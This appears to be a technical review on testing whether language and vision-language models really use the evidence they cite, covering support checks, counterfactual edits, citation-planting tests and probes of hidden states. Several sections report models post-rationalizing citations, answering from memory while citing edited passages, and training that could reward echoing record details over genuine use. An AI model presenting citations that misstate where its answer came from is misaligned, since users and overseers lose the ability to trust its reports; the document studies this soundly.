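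FACTS Grounding tests longer responses. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document and a request. It counts a response as grounded if the document supports it, whether or not the model used the document to produce it. In the second version, described by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and the score averages their verdicts. They also disqualify evasive responses, such as one that attributes a fall in revenue only to "challenges". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and GPT-5 scored 69.6%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

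Cheng and colleagues also compared the two judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their percentages imply that people found 68 responses unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected 33 of these and wrongly rejected 42 of the 252 supported responses. GPT-5 correctly rejected 46 and wrongly rejected 69. With these error rates, a model whose responses were all fully supported would score about 78%, barely above the top model on the leaderboard. The rates probably vary with the model being judged, but small differences near the top of the leaderboard may reflect the judges' mistakes as much as the models'.

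### Checking one source at a time

ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence into one premise. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvidenceRL* that this fails when there are many sources, such as the sections of a hospital record. The joined text can exceed the NLI model's input limit (512 tokens, or word pieces, for the model they used on legal questions), and irrelevant text makes the relevant line harder to detect. They did not compare a joined premise with their own method, but *ALiiCE* reports the same input-limit problem in ALCE, and Thakur and colleagues informally found that GPT-4o judged better with one passage at a time.

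Their method, focus-then-verify, starts with an anchor, which for heart patients is the main complaint and the history of the illness. It pairs the anchor with each other section of the record in turn, such as the physical exam or the imaging report, and with each retrieved document if there are any. An NLI model takes each pair as a premise and the answering model's reasoning as the hypothesis, and the method calculates

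Δ = P(entailment) − P(contradiction).

The final score is the Δ farthest from zero, with its sign kept. If the imaging report gives +0.85, the physical exam +0.10 and the heart tracing −0.20, the final score is +0.85. An average would be only +0.25, because sections with little bearing on the diagnosis would lower it.

This rule has drawbacks. If the heart tracing gave −0.90 instead, the score would fall from +0.85 to −0.90, even though the imaging report still supports the diagnosis almost as strongly as the tracing contradicts it. The method can also miss support that depends on two sections together, unless one of them is in the anchor. In the lease example, it would find no single clause that entails the date 1 March 2025.

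Tamo and colleagues used the score as a training reward, alongside rewards for correctness and format. They trained the small open model Llama-3.2-3B on 3,700 heart cases and tested it on 1,000 others. The share of its diagnoses that were both correct and scored above 0.5 for support rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. F1, which combines how many of its top three diagnoses were right with how many of the true ones it found, rose from 37.0 to 54.5. The support reward improved the reasoning's fit with the record but slightly reduced accuracy. Without it, the average support score was 56 out of 100 instead of 77, and F1 was 57.5 instead of 54.5.

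For another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of its correct bar exam answers that scored above 0.5 rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. The test had only 173 questions, so these figures are less certain.

The NLI model that scored the medical results also supplied the reward. When Tamo and colleagues scored five trained models with a different NLI model, the share of correct, supported diagnoses rose by 1 to 16 points, compared with almost 30 for Llama-3.2-3B under the original scorer. They suggest that the gains were smaller because the second scorer lacked medical training, and they take the improvement across all five models as confirmation that the models genuinely use the evidence. But both scorers check support, so the models may have learned either to use the record or to write reasoning that repeats more of its details.

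The scorer can also be erratic. For one patient, it gave +0.93 to reasoning from the model trained with the support reward and −0.35 to reasoning from a version trained on worked examples, although both mentioned the same blood test result and stress test abnormality.

### Remembered answers that pass

Gao and colleagues ran an experiment in which the evidence could not have affected the answers. ChatGPT answered questions without any passages, and a program then attached the most similar retrieved passage to each statement. On one dataset of factual questions, these answers were nearly as correct as those ChatGPT wrote when given the passages (38.3 against 40.4), but their citation recall was much lower (26.7% against 73.6%). Roughly a quarter of the statements still passed the support check, although ChatGPT wrote them without the passages cited for them.

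The low pass rate is little reassurance. Gao and colleagues found that the model often wrote correct statements that resembled none of the retrieved passages, which made a matching citation hard to find. A better search would let more of these statements pass, but the model still wouldn't be using any evidence. If the model can see the passages when it post-rationalizes, it can also word its answer to fit them.

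Requiring a model to quote evidence does not ensure that it used the evidence to reach its answer. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct models that give right answers without citing the evidence for them. When the passages are sufficient, the model must copy out the key sentences before it answers, and the reward measures how closely the quotation and the answer match reference versions. But a model that already knows the answer can earn the full reward by finding and quoting a sentence that contains it.

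*EvidenceRL* classifies a correct answer as a "lucky guess" only if the evidence contradicts its reasoning. If a model guesses a common diagnosis and then writes reasoning that fits the record, the paper counts the answer as "evidence-based". Finding out how often models do this requires changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes too.

### Evidence that the model misread

A support check can also fail an answer that the model did base on the evidence. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model describes a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet. It correctly says that A to G are white and that H and I are yellow and spell "HI", but it says the artist's name is white when it is black. The judge fails the whole response because of this contradiction, though the model almost certainly used the image and misread one detail. Hobbs and Hinson found similar mistakes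 in news summaries, some of which swapped two sides or gave a wrong time or quantity.

The judge is right to reject these claims, but a developer cannot tell from the rejection what to fix. The developer has to improve the model's reading if it misread a contract, but has to get it to consult the contract at all if it invented a clause.

### When support is a sign of use

The harder an answer is to guess without the evidence, the more strongly a supported answer suggests that the model used the evidence. Suppose a judge considers it equally likely that the model used the lease or did not, and a model that uses the lease gives a supported answer 95% of the time. If a model that doesn't use the lease would guess the notice period correctly 60% of the time, a supported answer raises the probability that the model used the lease from 50% to only 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30), or 61%. If the tenant instead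 asks for the landlord's account number, which a model would guess correctly at most 1% of the time, the probability rises to about 99% or more.

Support checks are well suited to catching an invented charge in a summary of a lease, or a finding that appears nowhere in a patient's record. They also give indirect evidence that a model used its source when the answer contains details it could hardly have guessed or remembered. But when the question is whether an X-ray shows a common disease, a correct answer passes just as easily if the model guessed or remembered it as if it read the X-ray carefully.

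## Changing the evidence and watching the answer

If a judge can run the model again, it can change the evidence and ask the same question, which tests more directly whether the model uses the evidence. Suppose someone edits clause 2 of the lease to change the notice period from two months to five. A model that relies on the clause should now answer "five months", while a model that relies on what leases usually say should still answer "two months". The edited lease is a counterfactual input, used to find out what the model would have answered if the evidence had been different.

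Only the evidence should change between the two runs. Many models generate words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Testers usually either set the model to output its most likely next word every time, or run the original input repeatedly to see how often the answer changes when the evidence doesn't.

### Blanking, masking and swapping

Replacing an image with a plain gray one removes all the evidence, as in a blind baseline, but here the tester compares individual answers. If an answer changes, the model needed something in the image. That could be anything from the edge of a lung to the fact that the image was a chest X-ray.

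A narrower test is to mask only the part of the evidence that settles the question. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether a photograph contained a named object, which it always did. The models answered yes 93–99% of the time. The rate fell only to 67–94% when the researchers painted the object's pixels black, and to 44–84% when they blacked out the whole rectangle around it. A mask that follows the outline leaves a silhouette, which probably explains part of the difference. A yes is not clearly a mistake when the silhouette remains, because a glove-shaped hole at the end of a baseball player's arm is evidence of a glove.

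Swapping avoids that ambiguity. Lan and colleagues had an image editor replace the object with an unrelated one, so that the correct answer became no. The six models in this test still answered yes to between 27% and 63% of the questions.

A tester can also swap the whole image for one from another question. The model still receives an ordinary, detailed image, and the only difference is that the image doesn't match the question.

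### Medical images that belong to another question

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested three versions of the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B by swapping whole images. The first was the original model. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward to train the second on text-only medical questions and the third on medical questions with images. Zafar and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and asked each one with the right image, a gray square and a random image from the same benchmark.

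On PathVQA, which asks about microscope images of tissue, the text-trained model scored 65% with mismatched images and 56% with the right ones. In Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, an account for general readers, the researchers suggest that "the actual image became a distraction". But the difference is nine questions out of 100 and could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 21 points worse with the right images to 5 points better. If the right images had merely distracted the model, replacing them with gray squares should also have helped, but the model scored only 52% with gray squares.

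On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the two trained models had equal accuracy with the right images but reacted differently to the changes.

| Training | Right image | Gray square | Mismatched image | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63% | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| Images and text | 63% | 44% | 46% | 29% |

The image-trained model lost 17 points of accuracy after the swap and the text-trained model lost 14, which suggests that the image-trained model relied more on the image. But the text-trained model changed its answers more often, which suggests the opposite. Zafar and colleagues give more weight to how often the answers changed, and conclude that most of the image-trained model's answers don't depend on the image.

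That doesn't follow, because an unchanged answer can be right for both images. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, a model that reads every image correctly would still give the same answer after half of all random swaps. The same objection applies to their "hallucinated visual reasoning rate", which counts every response that describes the image and keeps its answer after the swap.

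Over all 400 questions, the image-trained model changed its answer after 39.8% of swaps, compared with 48.2% for the original model, although it was slightly more accurate (58.8% against 56.5%). Training on images with an outcome reward seems to have made this model's answers less sensitive to the image, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

### Editing one decisive fact

Unlike a random swap, editing a single fact specifies what the new answer should be. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave models factual questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They counted the new answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false number and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded the cases that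 gave no clear result.

The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In one case, the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B answered 1977, the true year, and cited three of the passages. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for the other answers.

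Natural language inference models, the usual tools for checking support, could not distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of them gave the answers from memory a higher average entailment score (0.33) than the answers from the passages (0.21). Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with the answer it remembers. That can happen in ordinary use, but not in this experiment, because no passage cited for an answer from memory still contained the remembered number. The checker apparently failed to detect that the number had changed.

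An edit has to change every copy of the fact. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that read the year from the title therefore appeared to have answered from memory. Correcting this, and dropping questions that contained the number, cut the rate of apparent answers from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

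Some answers fit neither category. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In about a quarter of its cases, this model's answer included the number from the passages, the one from its training and an objection to the source. A judge should not penalize such answers, since the reader learns what the document contains and why it may be wrong.

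### Measuring how far the probability moves

Comparing answers is crude, because evidence can make a model much more confident without changing its answer. Where a tester can read the model's probabilities, a graded measure is available:

Δ = log p(answer | question, evidence) − log p(answer | question, altered evidence).

The tester keeps the original answer fixed and calculates how likely the model is to give it under each version of the evidence. A Δ of zero means the alteration did not change the probability of that answer. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

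| Answer | Alteration | With the original lease | With the altered lease | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months' notice | Clause deleted | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Two months' notice | Clause changed to five months | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| The landlord's account number | Number deleted | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.80 |

Deleting the clause leaves "two months" as the most likely answer, so comparing answers would show no effect, but Δ shows a small one. Changing the clause to contradict the answer produces a much larger Δ, so a value of Δ means little unless the tester also reports how the clause was altered.

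Models write an answer token by token, and Δ is the sum of the differences for each token. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) uses this sum for images and keeps only the tokens with the largest differences, because many words in a sentence follow from grammar. Abbas and colleagues tested how well such measures pick out answers from memory, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The difference at the disputed number alone scored about 0.77 on average across six models, compared with 0.67 for the difference over the whole sentence.

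Lan and colleagues measured something similar, the log-probability of yes minus that of no. According to the supplement to *Seeing without Looking*, the average was 4.56 for the original photographs, or odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of yes. It fell to 2.20 when they masked the object, 1.14 when they blacked out the rectangle, 1.05 when they swapped the object and −0.14 when the whole image was black. After the swap, the odds still favoured yes by about 3 to 1, even though the object was gone. The black image produced hardly any preference, so the remaining support for yes must have come from the rest of the scene. The image influenced these answers, but partly through details that did not settle the question.

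*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead adds up the absolute changes in the probability of every possible answer and halves the total. If "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the result is 0.3. This measure doesn't favour the original answer, but it doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction.

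### Planting words in a passage

Unlike the tests so far, which examine what an answer depends on, planting examines what a citation depends on. Wallat and colleagues reason that a faithful citation should stay where it is when someone adds irrelevant material and the answer remains the same. They had Command R+, a model Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents, answer questions from Wikipedia. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into a document the model had not cited for it and ran the model again.

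Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four datasets. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

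Khan and Bhuyan planted four words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, and the citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and the last uses other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia rate as roughly one in seven, which is accurate for Natural Questions and HAGRID but too high for QAMPARI.

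Their main improvement is a control in which they plant nothing. They subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage anyway:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

The second term is zero for passages the model had not cited. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model then reproduces its original answer because it always picks its most likely next word.

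For passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the control reverses an apparently large effect. With the words planted, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time. Without the words it cited them 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. The attributable rate was therefore negative, from −10.4 to −21.1 points. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the effect was positive, at 10.6 to 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues also tried to match citations to the original statement, so their 55% may not have the same problem, but they had no such control.

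The test shows that these citations partly follow the wording of a passage, so a reader cannot take them as a record of where the answer came from. A moved citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read about Ledger in the right passage and then chosen the citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, since they had told the model to answer only from the passages and the planted words were in the passage it cited. They did not check by hand how often that reading fits.

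### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan used the planting test to find out whether an outcome reward also improves citations. They tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search and answer questions. The agents were rewarded mainly for a correct final answer, though R-Search also received some reward for steps in its search. All three started from the same base model, so differences in architecture or earlier training cannot explain any gap between the agents and that model. The table gives the percentage of claims for which the citation moved to the planted words.

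| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Only one of the twelve differences from the base model was statistically significant, R-Search's increase of 3.0 points on RAGTruth (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers does not make citations more faithful. Their data support a weaker claim, because the design had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points, which on Natural Questions would mean halving the base rate. The study could easily have missed an improvement from 14% to 10%.

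The setting was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches but here received five fixed passages and had to answer in a set format. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the test covered different questions for different models. Still, the result is consistent with the rewards, since an agent is not penalized for citing the wrong passage when its answer is correct.

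### When the prior and the evidence agree

A removal test fails in cases like the Berlin example, where the model already knows the answer and also reads it in a document.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, created this situation deliberately. They took three methods that score each passage by how much the answer's probability falls when the passage is missing, and applied them to three open models before and after training the models on cybersecurity documents. All three methods gave lower scores after training, although the evidence was the same. They also ranked the passages differently, with agreement between the before and after rankings of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. A passage can therefore get a low score because it is irrelevant or because the model already knows what it contains.

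Abbas and colleagues address this by editing the passages so that they disagree with the model's priors. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims, so a removal test would have found no effect on them. After the edit, the model gave the false number for 191 of those 220 (87%), so it evidently followed the passages in those cases even though it knew the original answer.

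This control shows what the model does when the passage conflicts with its memory, and the judge has to infer what it did when they agreed. A model might answer from memory only after checking that the passage agrees, in which case it would also follow the edit. For most purposes a reader could count that as using the passage, because a different document would have led to a different answer. The control can also miss real use of the passage, because a model may have taken the true year from the original but then recognize the edited year as false and refuse to repeat it.

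Abbas and colleagues found that when they predicted an edit's result from the model's probabilities instead of making the edit, the predictions mostly reflected how well the model knew the answer beforehand. No matter how few answers they flagged as coming from memory, fewer than half of them had.

Two pieces of evidence can duplicate each other in the same way. If a summary page repeats the notice period, deleting clause 2 has no effect even if the model read the period in that clause. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) therefore pairs the removal test with its reverse, which keeps one sentence and removes the others. Suppose the probability of "two months" is 0.90 with the whole lease, 0.88 with clause 2 alone and 0.60 with no lease. Clause 2 alone then raises the probability by 28 percentage points, compared with 30 for the whole lease. The figure with no lease is needed because the 0.88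 could otherwise come entirely from the prior. Trinh and colleagues make the same comparison using accuracy instead of probability.

The duplicate can even be in the model's own reasoning. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, had a model count coloured objects in simple artificial scenes while reasoning in writing. Partway through an answer, they replaced the model's stored representation of the scene with that of another scene. If the model had not yet written down the colours it needed, its answers shifted towards the count in the other scene. Once it had written them down, the replacement had less effect, even though it had taken those colours from the image. A tester should therefore change the evidence before the model starts writing.

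### Inputs unlike anything in training

Models rarely see gray squares or half-black photographs in training, so their reaction to one may be a poor guide to how they treat ordinary images. In one of Lan and colleagues' experiments, the models could answer "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B did so 81% of the time when the researchers mixed the photographs with 75% random noise, but 5% of the time when they blacked out three quarters of each photograph. When the whole image was black, it and three other models answered no to every question, so a black image was not neutral for these models.

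Testers can guard against this by trying several alterations and relying on the results that agree. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a gray canvas, added noise, blurring and the removal of small patches, and argues that noise and blur leave the gist of the image intact. Testers can also swap in realistic evidence, such as an X-ray of a different patient.

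Even a realistic image can be a poor match for the question. In one swap described by Zafar and colleagues, "Is the liver normal?" was paired with a chest X-ray. The image-trained model declined to give a definite answer. The text-trained model called the liver normal, even though its response included the caveat that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver. The second response is alarming, but the question could no longer be properly answered from the image. A better swap would use another abdominal scan that shows a diseased liver.

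For the same reason, edited facts should be plausible. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, 8.2% when they moved it by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model can reasonably reject a nineteenth-century date for the iPhone, so the smallest edits give the fairest estimate.

### Disturbed answers and missed edits

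A changed answer does not prove that the model read the new evidence. The edit may have left visible traces in the image, or a small change to the input may have been enough to switch an uncertain model's answer. One control is an edit of similar size that doesn't change the correct answer, such as altering the cleaning charge in a lease when the question is about notice. If answers change as often after irrelevant edits as after relevant ones, the changes show only that the model is unstable. Khan and Bhuyan ran a control of this kind by replacing a passage with one from an unrelated question, without planting anything in it. The model cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the replacement alone could not explain the citations that moved after planting.

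If the answer changes to the one predicted from the edit, that is stronger evidence of grounding than a change alone. If the edited clause gives five months, a confused model might answer "one month" or "three months", but it would be unlikely to answer "five months" every time. Osaka and colleagues' result is convincing because the answers moved towards the count in the other scene instead of merely becoming less accurate.

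An unchanged answer can also mislead when the model used the image but failed to detect the edit. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) showed models the original and edited images together and asked them to compare the relevant feature. In several subject areas, the models often missed the difference even then. When a model fails this comparison, its unchanged answer to the edited image alone is weak evidence that it ignored the image.

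The edit itself may also have failed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports a manual check of 141 of its automatically edited images, in which the edit and its description were correct for 124, or 87.9%. If the object was still visible in the other 17, a model that read every image perfectly would seem to ignore about one edit in eight.

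## Reading evidence use from a model's internal activity

Changing the evidence takes at least one extra run per answer, and someone has to make a good edit. A judge with access to the model's weights can instead examine the numbers the model computes while it answers. A model processes its input in a stack of steps called layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token of the text or image. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict something about the model or its answer, while the model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind calculates

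p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a probability.

### Same words, different computation

A model can reach the same answer in different ways, so a probe can detect differences that the written answer doesn't show. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with a one-sentence document that either stated the answer or concerned another country. The models answered "Paris" either way, but the state they stored while answering differed. The researchers later gave two of the models documents that contradicted their memory and, during answering, shifted that state towards whichever source, memory or document, the model had not followed in the original run. Depending on the model and direction, 51–85% of the answers switched to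 the other source. Random shifts of the same size switched at most 4.1% in three of the four tests and 24% in the other. The internal difference therefore has some effect on which source a model uses, although Afendulev and colleagues caution that it may also reflect whether a relevant document was available.

Hidden states can also contain information that a model's own assessment misses. *CLOSE* (2026) examined objects that models mentioned when describing photographs. Among mentions that a model rated about equally likely to be real, the rating alone scored 0.50–0.77 at separating real objects from invented ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding hidden states raised this to 0.65–0.86.

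But a successful probe shows that information is available in a hidden state "whether or not the model uses it" to answer, as *CueClash* (2026) notes. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two Qwen models on images in which the correct count differs from the familiar one. When the models answered with the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer still gave the correct count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger one. In these cases, the models apparently encoded the correct count but answered from their priors.

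A probe for evidence use therefore has to predict whether the model used the evidence, not just what the image shows. To train one, researchers need examples labeled for that use, which they can't observe directly.

### Predicting mirages when the image is present

*Mirage Probes* gets its labels by running each question with and without the image and comparing the responses. It labels the with-image response as

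- **mirage-like** if both responses give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts),
- **non-mirage-like** if the response without the image expresses uncertainty because the image is missing, or states that the question cannot be answered without it, and
- **ambiguous** if the model answered without the image but the two responses differ. The researchers discarded these cases.

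A probe trained on such labels could learn which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings where one led to a mirage-like response and the other to a non-mirage-like one. Both responses in a pair therefore concern the same image and nearly the same question. The researchers trained probes on every layer of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, but do not report which layers worked best. They found no signal when they probed the separate network that encodes the image.

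The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on the main hidden state at each layer for these pairs. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The words-only classifier uses the response but no hidden states.

| Model | Benchmark | Linear probe | Words only | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
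| Qwen | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The linear probe beat the words-only classifier in every row, by only 1 to 13 points. When the researchers trained on a larger set of unpaired examples, the words-only classifier beat the linear probe on every benchmark for both models. Probes of individual attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, reached 81%. That figure is probably too high because the researchers picked the best head by its test accuracy. On a single test of 100 examples, the best of 1,000 probes that had learned nothing would score about 66% by chance. Averaging over several tests, as the researchers did, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

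The difference probe subtracts the model's hidden state without the image from its hidden state with the image. The researchers recommend it for classifying mirages, but it needs the no-image run, which also determined the label. The probe may partly detect whether the model objected to the missing image, which a judge could find out by reading the no-image response.

The researchers hypothesize that the model produces some mirages by answering from the wording of the question and others by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They base this on the higher classification accuracy for VQA-RAD, whose questions reveal little about the answer. On average, Ovis was less confident in the correct answer after reading a VQA-RAD question than after a prompt with no question, and more confident after reading an MMMU-Pro question. But VQA-RAD responses could be easier to classify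 for some other reason.

They also describe the labels as a behavioural proxy and their findings as correlational. A mirage-like label can be wrong when the prior and the image support the same answer, and a non-mirage-like label can be wrong because a model that objects to a missing image may still ignore one it receives. Even in the paired examples, two wordings can get opposite labels because only one prompted an objection in the no-image run, although the model treated the real image the same way both times. The researchers tried two other labelling rules and rejected them because the probes predicted those labels less well, but this doesn't necessarily make the chosen labels more accurate.

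### Labels from questions with only one source

With text, researchers can make better labels by leaving the model only one source for the answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, first tested whether a model could name a person, place or other entity without the Wikipedia passage about it. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so a correct answer had to come from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in, so a correct answer had to come from the passage.

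Brink and colleagues trained probes for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A linear probe that combined all the layers scored 0.91–0.92, where 1 is perfect. A probe on the final layer alone scored about 0.84, and classifiers that saw only the passage scored 0.65–0.68. The combined probe relied most on layers somewhat past the middle. It was also 92–99.6% accurate on two other sets of questions, a test of transfer that *Mirage Probes* did not include.

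One of those sets had no passages and the other always had them, so the probe could have been detecting only whether a passage was present. Brink and colleagues tested this by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. When the irrelevant passage contained the words of the answer, the probe's score fell to 0.72, so it depends partly on matching words. A more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, close to guessing.

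A judge most needs help when the model could have answered from either the passage or its memory. The probe attributed 87.1% of such answers to the passage, but the test can't show whether those attributions were correct. A stricter test uses passages that contradict the model's memory, because the answer then shows which source the model used. The probe scored 0.77–0.81 on these passages, which is a better guide to its performance on ordinary documents than the 0.91–0.92 it scored on examples with a single source. The probe from *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), trained on such contradictions, scored 0.64–0.76.

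### Confidence that should fall without the image

In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) train a probe to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, with no labels for evidence use. Their method, Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), uses black images only to shape that estimate.

For each training question, they record the model's hidden state just before it begins to answer, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. The same probe converts each state into a confidence, c(real) or c(black). Training penalizes wrong estimates of correctness for the real image and, when the model's answer was correct, adds

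penalty = max(0, γ − [c(real) − c(black)]),

where γ is the required gap. Suppose γ is 0.15 and the probe gives 0.80 with the real image. If it gives 0.75 with the black one, the gap is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.10. If it gives 0.60, there is no penalty. Once trained, the probe needs only the real image.

The penalty applies to every correct answer, including lucky guesses. If a model would have said "pneumonia" for any X-ray, training still pushes the probe to be more confident with the real image.

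Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and tested them on about 30,500 questions from seven datasets, including medical and financial ones. The table shows averages over five open models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a method that assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time has an error of 10 points. Separation is the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one.

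| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's probability that its answer is true | 38.0 points | 0.557 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 27.5 points | 0.656 |
| Ordinary probe, real images only | 9.3 points | 0.766 |
| BICR | 7.1 points | 0.786 |

Most of the improvement over asking the model comes from using a probe, and the black images add a little more. Removing the ranking penalty from BICR lowered separation by 3.3 points, to 0.753. Calibration results were less consistent, and another probing method beat BICR on two of the five models.

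Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested BICR on questions where replacing the image with a random natural one left the first word of the model's answer unchanged. These made up 30–63% of the questions, depending on the model. Some of the answers would have been right for either image, so this group is not a clean sample of prior-only answers. Qwen3-VL-8B was right more often on these questions (73.5%) than on the rest (65.9%), and BICR's average confidence in its answers to them was 0.69. They consider this confidence appropriate because a correct answer should get a high score even if the model didn't use the image.

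They are right if the aim is to estimate correctness, but it means that BICR cannot judge evidence use on its own, because it would approve a correct guess about an X-ray. It is more useful for catching guesses that turn out wrong. On questions where the model was confident, wrong and unaffected by the swap, BICR gave an average confidence of 0.44–0.49 for four of the models, 0.05–0.17 below the next-best trained method. For the fifth, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, it still gave 0.71.

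### Attention to the image

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LookBack*, score answers without training a probe. As a model writes each token, its attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, including those that represent the image. For token t, let A be the share of this attention that goes to the image, averaged over all heads and layers, and let p be the probability the model gave to the token. The token's score is

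u = log p + α log A,

and the answer's score is an average of u in which each token has a weight proportional to A raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, a word with 20% of its attention on the image counts four times as much as a word with 5%. The constants α and λ control how much attention to the image matters.

The researchers were responding to a weakness in ordinary confidence scores. They used one of these scores to pick the best of 25 answers, then removed the image and scored the same answers again. The top-scoring answer was the same 36–64% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. They conclude that removing the image "barely changes" the selection. That is too strong, since the selection changed in at least a third of cases, but it should have changed more often if the score depended on the image.

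With three open models, choosing answers by LookBack raised average scores across four benchmarks by about 3 to 3.5 points over random choice, and by 0.7 to 1.7 points over the best alternative for each model. A perfect selector would have averaged 81–93%, compared with 64–72% for LookBack, so LookBack missed most of the possible improvement.

As a control, Cho, Kim and colleagues scored the same 25 answers with a random image. On questions about photographs, LookBack's accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 67.6% to 59.5%, slightly below random selection. This shows that the score depends on which image is present, but not that the model relied on the image when it wrote the answers.

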